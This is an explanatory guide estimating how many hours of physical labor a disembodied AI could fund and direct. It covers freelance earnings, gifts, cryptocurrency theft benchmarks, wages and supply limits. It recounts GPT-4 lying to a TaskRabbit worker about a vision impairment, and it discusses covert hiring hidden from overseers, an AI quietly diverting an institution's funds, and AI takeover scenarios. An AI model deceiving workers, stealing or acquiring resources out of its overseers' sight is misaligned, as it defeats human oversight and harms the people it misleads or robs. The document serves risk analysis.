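# How much physical labor could a disembodied AI buy and direct? A guide to making the estimate

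## What is being estimated, and the formula for it

A disembodied AI acts only through computers and networks and has no robots of its own. It can write messages, place orders and move money, but it cannot do physical work itself. Many people already do physical work for customers they never meet, taking instructions and payment online, and an AI with access to a payment account can be one of those customers. The quantity being estimated is the number of hours of physical work per year that an AI could obtain this way.

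*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper, describes how an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision) can hire people through ordinary freelance platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. A user gives the agent a credit card or a login, and the agent writes to workers, fills in the forms and makes the payment. This gives the agent the use of whatever the hired person can do, such as driving, moving objects or meeting someone face to face. It also gives the agent the use of their senses, since a courier can report that the food smells bad. RentAHuman is a marketplace for AI agents to hire people, though *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes its success as symbolic so far. No legal system recognizes the hiring AI as a person, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

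One reason to count the hours of labor an AI could get is that informed people disagree widely about how many human workers it would need for large undertakings. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves running with no people at all. Cotra raises an easier milestone on the way, an AI population that depends on about a thousand people doing unskilled work, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee thinks the number of people would be more like tens of millions. How much labor an AI could get is a separate question from how much it would need, and it also bears on the claim in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs without bodies could recruit people, make money and eventually overpower humanity.

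### The TaskRabbit test of 2023

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person is very small. Before releasing its GPT-4 model in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) summarizes one exercise in a few lines. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asks them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asks, half joking, whether the customer is a robot. The model replies that it has a vision impairment, and the worker sends the solution.

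*The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' account of its own test, describes a much larger role for the testers. They chose the goal of hiring a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They supplied the TaskRabbit login, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it, described each screen to it in text, and was fairly forgiving when a command was ambiguous.

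Within that setup, the model wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from the list and answered the worker's questions. The account was created about 15 minutes after the first greeting. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and decided to delegate it to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle, asked the question about robots, accepted the answer and solved a second, but by then the puzzle had timed out. The model left five stars and a 10% tip, and the researchers stopped there because they did not want to press the worker further.

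This is decent evidence that a model of 2023 could word a job, choose a worker and keep that worker cooperative, if necessary by lying. It is almost no evidence about scale, because it involved one worker and one paid hour, on a job done at a keyboard. Before the worker replied, the software around the model had already displayed a warning that the model was near the limit of how much text it could handle at once. OpenAI found overall that GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources on its own. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) then tested four simple agents on 12 tasks of this general kind, without rescuing the ones that got stuck. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, although the testers warned that they could not rule out much better results from the next generation. These models are now several generations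 old, so the findings set no limit on what current ones can do.

### Commissioning, directing, and who knows about it

Commissioning means getting people to do physical work, by payment or persuasion. Directing means instructing, checking and correcting them while they do it. An AI can commission work without directing it, for example by paying a moving company whose foreman directs the movers. Directing takes more work. Cotra imagines an AI directing workers who lack its expertise, through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in which workers carry phones with cameras and microphones. The AI follows what each worker does, gives specific advice in real time, and adjusts the plan for everyone else on the project.

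Lee and Cotra disagree about how far an AI's directions can replace a worker's skill. Lee points to semiconductor plants, where thousands of people know things about particular machines that aren't in any textbook, so an AI that had read everything might still not know what to tell a worker. Cotra replies that AI systems could learn such things by training on the work itself or by trial and error. Lee also doubts that people would put up with being directed this way. These doubts matter for the estimate because missing knowledge would limit which jobs an AI could direct, and unwillingness to be directed would limit who would take them.

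Commissioning is open when the people responsible for the AI know both its role in the work and the purpose of the work. Otherwise it is covert. The definition depends on what these people know because they are usually best placed to cut off the AI's money or shut it down. What the workers believe doesn't affect the classification. The TaskRabbit worker thought the customer was a person with poor eyesight, but the commissioning was open because the researchers in charge of the model were following every message.

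The estimate also depends on whether the AI is working for its owner or against them. An AI working for its owner has whatever budget the owner allows and nothing to hide from them. An AI working against its owner has only what it can earn, be given or take without the owner's agreement, and it will normally have to work covertly. Krook separates an agent that carries out its user's instructions from one that is given a lawful objective and goes beyond it, because of its own misaligned goals, instructions that an outsider slipped into its input, or plain error. An agent that goes beyond its objective is still spending the owner's money, but partly for purposes the owner didn't set. Its work is covert to the extent that the owner is unaware of it, even if the agent never tried to hide anything.

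### The formula

The amount of useful work is:

useful hours per year = min(B/c, S, D) × y

- B is the yearly budget for labor.
- c is the all-in cost of an hour: the wage plus fees, travel, tools, idle time and other extras. Major materials and premises have a budget of their own.
- S is the supply ceiling, the most hours the AI could obtain in a year from the workers available.
- D is the direction capacity, the most worker-hours the AI can instruct and check in a year.
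- y is the yield, the useful work obtained per paid hour, compared with an hour of ordinary well-managed work.

The TaskRabbit test gives a first idea of c. The model offered $20 for a job of under an hour, and the payment screen showed a total of $28.64. At that price, the $250 card would have paid for just under nine hours.

"Min" means the smallest of the three quantities in the brackets, each of which is a ceiling on the hours of work the AI can get in a year. An hour of directed work takes place only if the AI can pay for it, somebody is available to do it, and the AI has the capacity to instruct and check it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has money for 2 million hours, could find workers for 5 million and can direct 400,000. It gets 400,000 hours. The smallest quantity is the binding limit. In this example it is direction, so doubling the budget would add nothing.

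Each of the three ceilings is measured in hours, so multiplying them together would give hours cubed, which is not an amount of work. The yield is a ratio that applies to every hour, so we multiply the hours by it. With a yield of 0.5, the 400,000 paid hours in the example amount to 200,000 useful hours.

The minimum is a simplification, since the three limits are not fully independent. Higher pay attracts more workers, which raises S, but it also raises c. An AI can raise D by hiring human foremen to do some of the checking, but this adds a share of a foreman's wage to the cost of every hour worked. Anyone using the formula therefore has to take all the terms from the same arrangement, and should not combine the workers available at $60 an hour with the cost of workers at $20. An AI can also direct more people than it can properly check, which gets it more hours but a lower yield.

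Unpaid helpers lower c, but rarely to zero, because someone still has to pay for their travel and tools. S always refers to a particular place and skill. In Lee's example, the work is at a mine in Chile, so the person doing it has to be there too, and idle workers elsewhere do not add to S, however many there are.

For a covert effort, the estimate also needs the time until somebody exposes or stops it. The formula gives a yearly rate, so an effort that runs at full size for six months produces half of the yearly figure, and less if hiring takes up part of the six months. An estimate of how long the effort will last starts with the leak rate, which is the chance per year that any one participant exposes it. Each additional worker adds hours but is also one more person who might talk.

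### Three budgets to carry through

Three budgets serve as reference cases. The first estimates for all three use a placeholder labor cost of $50 an hour to keep the arithmetic easy. A worker-year is 2,000 hours of one person's work, so it costs $100,000 at this rate.

| Budget | Hours it pays for at $50 | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000, once | 2,000 | 1, for one year |
| $100 million a year | 2 million a year | 1,000 |
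| $10 billion a year | 200 million a year | 100,000 |

The table gives only B/c, the money limit. It assumes that the workers exist and that the AI can direct them, which is safe for one person but doubtful for 100,000. It also uses a single rate of $50 an hour. At $25 the numbers of workers would double, and at $100 they would halve. Later steps replace the $50 with actual costs for different kinds of work and estimate the other terms.

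Even with a placeholder in it, the table is relevant to the dispute between Cotra and Lee. The middle budget would pay for the thousand people in Cotra's milestone. Ten million people, the low end of Lee's "tens of millions", would cost $1 trillion a year, a hundred times the largest budget.

### What an estimate good to a factor of ten can do

Nobody can fill in these terms precisely, and the result might be ten times too high or too low. A rough estimate is still useful because the possibilities are so far apart that it can distinguish a work crew from the staff of a large corporation. The three reference cases range from one worker to 100,000, and Cotra's and Lee's figures differ by a factor of at least 10,000.

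Some terms can also be badly wrong without changing the estimate. If an AI has money for 2 million hours of labor and the market could supply somewhere between 50 million and 500 million, the second figure doesn't need to be more precise. Only the binding limit and the yield affect the result, so it makes sense to find out roughly which limit binds before refining any of the terms.

The errors that remain tend to partly cancel. Suppose money is the binding limit, so that the result depends on B, c and y, and each of these is typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The result would be off by a factor of 27 if all three errors pushed it the same way, but if the errors are independent, the typical combined error is a factor of 3 to the power √3, or about 6.7, because independent errors on a logarithmic scale add up as the square root of the sum of their squares. The errors may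 not be independent, though. Someone inclined to think AI is powerful may well overestimate its income and yield and underestimate its costs.

Davidson and Hadshar work at about this level of precision. They multiply factors of roughly 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organizations and 2 for more people in manual jobs, and conclude that physical output would increase about tenfold. They call the work a rough research note and say they are uncertain how large the gains would be.

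Accuracy to within a factor of ten is not enough when the amount of labor required falls inside the range of the estimate. If a project needs 3,000 workers and the estimate is 1,000, give or take a factor of ten, we can't tell whether the project is possible. The only remedy is to find better evidence for the binding limit.

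## How much money an AI could earn, be given or take

The first term in the formula is B, the yearly budget for labor. An AI can earn money, receive it from people who trust or admire it, or steal it. The estimates below give a low, middle and high figure for each source, after subtracting the cost of the computing the AI needs to get the money.

### Earned: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI agents can do work that people pay for. It collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Most were bought from experienced freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. An agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version.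 Three human evaluators compare the two versions and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the early rise came from better working conditions. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

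The professionals in the index charged an average of $633 per project, with a median of $200. The average project took them 29 hours, so they earned about $22 an hour. The agents' early successes were mostly on cheaper projects. Manus succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. If Fable 5.2's successes are skewed toward cheaper projects to the same degree, the 41% of projects it succeeded on would be worth about 20% of the total.

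### From a success rate to an income

Computing costs must be subtracted from an AI's earnings. The Center for AI Safety allowed $150 of computing per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Suppose Fable 5.2 spends $150 on every project, is paid in full for the 41.3% that clients accept and gets nothing for the rest. At the average price of $633, each attempt brings in $261, or $111 after computing costs. That would pay for about two hours of physical work at the placeholder rate of $50 an hour. With Fable 5's success rate, each attempt would lose $50, so on these assumptions AI freelancing became profitable only in the second half of 2026. At the median price of $200, even Fable 5.2 would lose $67 per attempt.

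These margins are rough. The $150 was a cap that most projects were not supposed to reach, so the real cost is probably lower. An AI could also bid only for work that it does well, but it would need to judge its own work accurately. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of the human evaluators, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.3%. A freelancer with such poor judgment would deliver a lot of bad work and soon get bad ratings.

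Total demand also limits what an AI could earn. Clients spent $914 million on Upwork in the third quarter of 2026, and their spending over the first nine months amounts to a yearly rate of about $3.8 billion (Upwork, 2026). Multiplying this by 41.3%, which gives $1.6 billion, would be a bad way to estimate an AI's possible income there, because the index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and excludes jobs that involve physical labor, working in a team or dealing with the client along the way. An AI could also sell work elsewhere, but all the spending on Upwork is well under half of the largest reference budget.

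Any AI looking for this work would also face competitors with the same abilities. Anyone can rent Fable 5.2 for $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. Other freelancers can use it to bid for the same projects, and clients can use it instead of hiring anybody. Upwork (2026) told investors in August that simpler work was continuing to shift toward automation. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do. Writing makes up a large part of ChatGPT use, and postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. In 43 of the 63 categories compared, either heavy ChatGPT use went with a shrinking share of postings or light use went with a growing share, as one would expect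 if AI were replacing freelancers.

Prices are also under pressure. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than 2 million contracts. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. The hourly rate became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, job history and ratings became worse ones. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the number of generative-AI and creative contracts on Upwork rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, but the average income per contract fell by 13%. If the AI freelancer in the example had to cut its price by 13%, its margin would drop from $111 to $77 per attempt, because its computing costs would stay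 the same. A 43% cut would reduce the margin to zero.

Some evidence points the other way. Chin and colleagues found that AI-related projects had fixed budgets about 52% higher than comparable projects, and Upwork says that contracts of $100,000 or more increased by 7% in a year. A capable AI might therefore do better by moving up to large projects than by competing for small ones near the index's median price of $200. But it would have trouble winning large projects, because a new account has no track record and Huxiu reports that nearly half of the AI-related technical postings ask for expert-level experience.

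An AI also needs someone to hold its accounts, since it is not a legal person and cannot sign a contract. Upwork now lets freelancers use AI agents to find work, send proposals and deliver files, but the account and the earnings belong to the freelancer. An AI that works for its owner can use the owner's accounts, but one that works against its owner needs another person or company to hold the account, and that account holder can keep the money.

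### What autonomous agents have earned

Agents left to make money by themselves have tiny documented profits. In *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* (agenthustler), a developer reports that an agent running on a small server made its first $6.74 in April 2026, after 41 days and more than 200 runs. *Field notes from an AI agent given £20 and 12 months* (Wren Collective) describes a contest between five agents to build the most profitable business in a year, with a human operator handling the banking and legal side. These are anecdotes about cheap experiments, so they are weak evidence of what the best current models could earn with proper funding.

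In a longer experiment, Anthropic had an AI called Claudius manage a shop. Claudius at first gave away too many goods and discounts. Anthropic then added a second AI as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The shop began to make money, though Anthropic suspects this happened in spite of the new executive.

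An AI could also try to earn money by trading, which has the advantage of needing no customers. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports a trial in which AI agents traded in live currency markets. Alibaba's Qwen finished 9.9% up and DeepSeek 15.1% down, and the agents that traded more did not reliably earn more. Luck alone might produce a spread like this. Even if an AI could dependably earn 9.9% a year, it would need someone to provide about $1 billion in capital to make $100 million a year.

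The low estimate for earned income is therefore zero. The middle estimate uses the margin of $111 per attempt. To make a profit of $1 million a year, an AI would have to attempt about 9,000 projects and get 3,700 of them accepted, for total sales of $2.35 million. Those sales would be only 0.06% of the spending on Upwork, so demand would not be the limit, and a well-run business with an AI doing the work could plausibly make that profit.

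The high estimate is $100 million. At the same margin, earning that much would take 900,000 attempts and 6% of all spending on Upwork. More than half a million of those projects would be rejected, and Upwork has only 763,000 active clients. An AI could reach this figure only with larger projects, a much higher success rate or a successful product of its own, and each of these would probably take a company with staff and a reputation. Firms can earn far more with AI, but that money belongs to the firm, so only the part the AI is allowed to spend counts toward the estimate.

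### Given: owners and admirers

In published experiments, owners have so far trusted their agents with small sums, such as the £20 in the contest and the $250 card in the TaskRabbit test. Ordinary business use could raise these sums quickly. In August 2026 Upwork opened a connection that lets clients' AI agents draft job posts and search for workers. Work that began this way grew by more than 150% in October, from a base that Upwork didn't disclose. Upwork's average active client spends $5,418 a year. An average client that left all its hiring to an agent would entrust it with about that much a year, enough for roughly 100 hours of labor at $50 an hour.

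The best-known case of an AI receiving gifts is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, set up to post on the social network X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, a stranger created a cryptocurrency called GOAT based on one of the chatbot's running jokes. The chatbot promoted GOAT, and admirers sent some of the coins to its wallet. The holdings were soon worth more than $1 million on paper, and journalists called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

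Much of this fortune would have been hard to turn into wages. GOAT lost most of its value within months, and selling a large holding of such a coin drives the price down further. Ayrey also controlled the wallet, so the chatbot could spend only what Ayrey agreed to. The case is good evidence that an AI can attract $50,000 from one rich admirer, but weaker evidence that it can attract millions. It also depended on a speculative market and the chatbot's novelty.

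A reasonable low estimate for money given to an AI is $1,000, for a hobbyist's experiment. A middle estimate is $100,000, which is twice Andreessen's gift and no more than some companies spend on a single Upwork contract. The high estimate depends entirely on the owner. A government or a very large company could put an AI in charge of $10 billion a year, though no experiment described here comes close to that.

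### Taken: tests of theft and the record of real thefts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench to measure in dollars how much AI agents could steal. It consists of 405 smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency without a person approving each transaction. Thieves had robbed all of them between 2020 and 2025. The researchers gave each agent an hour with a simulated copy of the blockchain and counted the simulated money it ended up with.

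Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the contracts, for $550 million in simulated theft. This total is nearly useless as a forecast, because the models may have read about the thefts during training. The researchers therefore separately examined the 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates their training data ends. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded on 19 of these, for at most $4.6 million. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the money, so the total depended mainly on how much the contracts happened to hold. An AI that missed those two would have got less than $400,000.

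Even the $4.6 million comes from contracts already known to be vulnerable. To see what an agent would make if it had to search, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue. GPT-5's computing cost $3,476, so its profit was $218. Other people were looking too, and before long an outsider had rescued the money at risk from one of the flaws and a real thief had taken about $1,000 through the other.

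Models improved quickly on this kind of task. Simulated revenue on the 2025 contracts had been doubling every 1.3 months, and the cost of a successful attempt was falling. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a similar test with 117 flaws from security audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them in February 2026, and GPT-5, about six months older, scored 33.3%. These scores can't be converted into dollars, because the flaws were already public, the test ran on an isolated copy of a blockchain, and OpenAI points out that heavily used contracts get much more scrutiny and may be harder to rob. The models available now are stronger. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2 capable enough to be misused in wide-reaching cyberattacks, so it blocks many requests about cybersecurity.

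Extending the 1.3-month doubling very far would be a mistake. One more year at that pace would multiply $4.6 million by about 600, to $2.8 billion. The tracing company Chainalysis put all cryptocurrency theft worldwide in 2025 at about $3.4 billion. Xiao and colleagues expect the trend to level off. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and only a limited number of badly written contracts hold a lot of money.

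Real thefts are a better guide to the upper end. In November 2025 a thief took more than $120 million from Balancer, a service for trading cryptocurrencies. The largest theft of that year, in February, took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, nearly half of the yearly total. The FBI attributed it to North Korea. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive reported that about 4% of the money was frozen, that investigators could still trace 69%, and that they had lost track of 28%. This suggests that the thieves could by then spend roughly $400 million without being traced.

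The low estimate for money taken is zero, since an AI might be caught, beaten to the money or unwilling to steal. The middle estimate is $1 million a year. This is between the $4.6 million that three models took in simulation and the total of about $400,000 when the two richest contracts are excluded. The high estimate is $400 million from a one-time theft. It assumes that an AI working alone could steal as much as the most successful state-backed thieves of 2025 and would lose control of the same proportion of the money.

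### What supports each budget

| Source | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned | $0 | $1 million a year | $100 million a year |
| Given | $1,000 | $100,000 | $10 billion a year |
| Taken | $0 | $1 million a year | $400 million, once |

The middle figures are accurate to within perhaps a factor of ten, and the high ones describe what would be possible if nearly everything went well for the AI. Adding the three sources together makes little difference to the estimate, because the largest source is usually much larger than the other two.

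The figures account for the computing needed to get the money, but an AI also needs computing to plan and to deal with its workers. At Fable 5.2's prices, a single copy that writes a million tokens a day costs $14,600 a year, not counting the tokens it reads. That is about 15% of a $100,000 budget and about 0.015% of a $100 million one, although a large workforce would need many copies. If the AI is working for its owner, the owner may pay for this computing, but an AI that has broken away has to buy it from its own budget.

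The smallest reference case, a one-time sum of $100,000, is well supported. Andreessen's gift would have covered half of it, the middle estimate for earnings covers it ten times over, and many people could afford to give an AI that much. The AI would need a person willing to hold the account, but not an institution.

There is much less evidence that an AI could get $100 million a year on its own. It would need to earn at the very top of the range, or repeat something like the Balancer theft every year. A single theft of $400 million would last four years if the AI kept control of the money that long. A company could supply the same amount without these difficulties, so in practice an AI with this budget would nearly always get it from a company. The company need not know what it is paying for. An AI that managed $10 billion a year of an institution's spending would have $100 million a year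 if it diverted 1% unnoticed.

In the largest case, $10 billion a year, the money has to come from a government or a very large company that has put the AI in charge of it or hasn't noticed that the AI controls it. All the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 and a year of spending on Upwork add up to about $7.2 billion, so an AI that captured both would still fall short.

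## What an hour of physical work costs

The first estimates used a placeholder of $50 for c, the all-in cost of an hour. The actual cost depends mostly on the country, then on the skill required and whether the AI hires people for single jobs or steady work.

### Wages in three countries

The table shows hourly pay before any extras, converted at round rates of 18 Mexican pesos and 1,450 Rwandan francs to the dollar.

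| Work | United States | Mexico | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled labor | $22.66 | $2.33 | $0.28 |
| Delivery | $18.85 | $1.98 | $0.76 |
| Skilled trades | $30.38 | $2.69 | $0.59 |
| Laboratory technicians | $28 (assumed) | $2.62 | $0.76 |

The American figures for construction laborers, couriers and electricians are May 2025 medians from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Plumbers earn almost the same as electricians, at $30.67 an hour. The $28 for laboratory technicians is an assumption, set slightly below electricians' pay.

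The Mexican figures are averages for the first quarter of 2026. Mexico's economy ministry, the Secretaría de Economía, publishes monthly pay and weekly hours for each occupation, so hourly pay has to be calculated. According to its *Support Workers in Construction and Plumbing*, a construction helper earns 7,650 pesos a month for 42.1 hours a week. That is about 182 hours a month, or 42 pesos an hour. The other rows come from the ministry's pages on *Electricians and Linemen*, *Deliverers Workers Courier and Freight (Walking and Cycling)* and *Medical Laboratory Technicians*. A van driver would cost a little more than the $1.98 in the table, since pay in *Industrial Machinery Operators, Assemblers, Drivers and Transport Drivers* works out to $2.39 an hour. The ministry's wider group of science technicians earns about $2.82 an hour.

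The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Labour Force Survey Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives average hourly pay of 408 francs in agriculture, 849 in industry and 1,100 in services, and 723 francs ($0.50) for all employees. For each kind of work, the table uses the average for the nearest sector. The services average includes office staff and civil servants, so it is probably too high for a courier and too low for a laboratory technician.

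An American construction laborer earns nearly ten times as much as a Mexican one and about 80 times as much as a Rwandan farm worker. The premium for skill is also smaller in Mexico, where an electrician earns 15% more per hour than a construction helper, compared with 34% more in the United States.

Some of these wages are lower than an employer could legally pay. At 42 pesos an hour, a Mexican construction helper makes about 335 pesos in an eight-hour day. WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* lists the legal daily minimum for a farm laborer in most of Mexico as 356 pesos. The survey average can be lower than that because 94.7% of construction helpers work informally. The American figures leave out overtime, benefits and self-employed workers, so they do not measure what an independent handyman charges a customer.

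### From a $20 wage to the all-in cost

Suppose an AI hires an American worker for a job with four hours of actual work. The base rate is $20 an hour, but the AI offers 20% more because it is booking at short notice and the request is slightly odd. The worker also spends half an hour traveling and half an hour waiting for someone to open the door, and expects pay for both.

| Item | Whole job | Per hour of work |
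|---|---|---|
| Wage, 4 hours at $20 | $80.00 | $20.00 |
| Premium for short notice and an odd request, 20% | $16.00 | $4.00 |
| Travel, half an hour's pay plus $4 in fares | $16.00 | $4.00 |
| Waiting, half an hour's pay | $12.00 | $3.00 |
| Payroll tax and insurance, 11.4% of pay | $13.68 | $3.42 |
| Platform or agency fee, 25% of pay | $30.00 | $7.50 |
| Small tools and supplies | $4.00 | $1.00 |
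| Total | $171.68 | $42.92 |

With the extras included, an hour of work at a $20 wage costs about $43. The extras more than double the cost partly because the tax and the fee apply to the premium and to paid travel and waiting, as well as to the basic wage.

Only the payroll line comes from official statistics. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), part-time workers in private industry earn an average of $20.15 an hour, and their employers pay another $2.30 an hour for legally required benefits such as Social Security and unemployment insurance. A customer who hires a freelancer doesn't pay for these benefits directly, but freelancers have to cover their own taxes and insurance, so they tend to charge more.

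The other extras are assumptions, and the fee may be too low. In the TaskRabbit test, the total on the payment screen was 43% above the model's offer. A 43% fee would raise the example's total to about $48 an hour. Short jobs cost more per hour. If the work took one hour instead of four, with the same travel and waiting, that hour would cost about $70.

Steady work costs about a third less per hour than the one-off job because there is no platform fee or premium and the worker pays for the commute. The same part-time workers cost their employers $25.20 an hour including benefits, or about $29 with tools and the same proportion of waiting. To get this price, the AI needs a company that can put people on a payroll. The average hourly cost for all private employers in the United States, whose workers earn more, is $46.89 before tools and waiting.

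In a poor country, some of the extra costs shrink and others grow relative to the wage. Rwanda LMIS's *Elementary Occupations*, a government labor-market page, counts 2.4 million people in unskilled jobs, 98.9% of them employed informally, so employers seldom pay social security contributions for them. But a phone costs roughly the same everywhere. If the AI has to provide a $100 phone to send instructions, the phone equals five hours of pay for the American worker and more than 350 hours for a Rwandan farm worker. Doubling an hourly wage of $0.28 therefore doesn't give the full cost, at least for work the AI directs itself.

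### Labor as a part of the project's cost

Many projects spend less on labor than on other things. Davidson and Hadshar put human labor at "very roughly half" of the cost of producing physical capital, such as machines and factories. An AI would probably spend a smaller share on its own workers, because the price of the steel and machines it buys already includes the wages of the people who made them.

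A factory is the hardest case. Davidson and Hadshar use US Bureau of Economic Analysis data to show that in 2022 American manufacturing had about $2 of buildings and equipment for every $1 of value it added that year. Assuming wages take half of the value added, the buildings and equipment are worth about four years of wages. An AI that had to pay for a new factory and its first year of wages could therefore spend only about a fifth of its budget on labor. It would also have to buy materials, which would reduce that share further.

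Other expenses also limit how much labor a small budget can buy. Suppose an AI has $100,000 to set up and run a workshop for a year. Using invented but ordinary figures, it spends $24,000 on rent, $30,000 on machines, $15,000 on materials, and $6,000 on permits and insurance. The remaining $25,000 buys 500 hours of labor at $50 an hour, compared with 2,000 hours if the whole budget had gone to labor. In construction, the AI would also have to buy or lease land, and a pending permit can leave a crew idle on full pay.

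Speed adds to the cost. Davidson and Hadshar say that complex factories often take more than a year to build, although people trying hard have built very ambitious ones in less time. They expect building one in weeks to cost far more. An AI in a hurry would therefore get fewer hours of work from the same budget, even if wages stayed the same.

Deliveries, inspections and moving furniture need hardly any materials, so nearly all of the money can go to labor. An AI can also avoid buying equipment by hiring a contractor who already owns the machines a job needs, or by ordering parts from an existing factory. The price then includes a small share of the equipment's cost.

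In the formula, B is therefore the total budget multiplied by the share left for labor. An AI with $100 million a year can buy 1,000 worker-years at $50 an hour if it spends everything on labor, 500 if it spends half and 200 if it spends a fifth. An error in this share can change the estimate as much as an error in the wage.

### Cheap labor far away or expensive labor nearby

Online work can go to the cheapest competent person in the world, because the result can be sent over the internet for free. Physical work usually has to happen where the object is. Fixing a leaking pipe in Chicago takes a plumber in Chicago, who charges Chicago prices. Bringing in a plumber from Mexico would not avoid those prices, because the plumber would need permission to work, a flight and somewhere to stay, and once in Chicago could earn Chicago wages from other customers.

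Even within a poor country, workers are less mobile than a national wage figure suggests. In Rwanda, 83.3% of employed people walk to work, and 91.2% do in rural areas, according to the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda. A buyer who needs workers beyond walking distance has to pay for transport or housing. Wages also differ between regions. Mexican construction helpers average 13,700 pesos a month in Baja California Sur, nearly 80% more than the national average.

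The AI can choose where the work is done when the product can be shipped, as with furniture or assembled equipment. Suppose an hour of work costs $50 near the destination and $5 far away. Moving the work saves $45 an hour if it takes the same number of hours in both places. On a 100-hour job, that saves $4,500, which shipping, customs and a local organizer could easily use up. On a 10,000-hour job, it saves $450,000, which would cover a good deal of all three.

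The saving is smaller as a share of the whole project's cost. If labor is a quarter of the cost, a 90% cut in the price of labor lowers the total by only 22.5%, assuming machines and materials cost no more in the new place. Cheap labor helps most when the work takes many hours and little equipment, and the product is easy to ship.

### Three costs, and what the budgets buy

The low estimate for c is $5 an hour, roughly double the $2.33 that a Mexican construction helper earns, with the doubling taken from the American example. The middle estimate is $50. An American construction laborer earns $22.66, and the additions from the worked example bring this to about $48, so the placeholder is reasonable for unskilled American labor hired by the job.

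The high estimate is $150, for an American electrician or a similarly skilled worker sent by a firm. The same additions bring an electrician's $30.38 to about $64. The rest of the $150 is an allowance for the firm's van, license, insurance, unbilled hours and profit, and it is the least certain part of the three estimates.

An hour of physical work in Rwanda could cost less than $5. But at $1 an hour, the largest reference budget would pay for 5 million worker-years, and only about 4.8 million people in Rwanda have jobs. A price that low might hold for a small project with little equipment, but it is not a sensible basis for estimating what the large budgets could buy.

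| Budget | Worker-years at $5 | At $50 | At $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, once | 10 | 1 | 0.33 |
| $100 million a year | 10,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
| $10 billion a year | 1 million | 100,000 | 33,000 |

These figures are for a budget spent entirely on labor. For a project like the workshop, which spends a quarter of its budget on labor, every number in the table would be a quarter as large.

Even at the low price, the largest budget would pay for only a tenth of the ten million workers at the low end of Lee's range.

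The low price is also the hardest to sustain at scale. Mexico has 1.55 million construction helpers, and a million worker-years would occupy more than half of them for a year. Anyone hiring that many would have to outbid their current employers, and would soon pay more than $5 an hour.

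## How many workers the market could supply

The supply ceiling, S, is hard to estimate from a hiring site because sites usually advertise how many people have signed up, which is far more than anyone could put to work. RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents can hire people, advertised more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026. If every profile belonged to a full-time worker, they could supply nearly eight times the 100,000 worker-years that the largest reference budget buys at $50 an hour.

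### From profiles to hours

A better estimate leaves out the people who couldn't or wouldn't do the job:

S = registered × active × nearby × qualified × willing × hours per person

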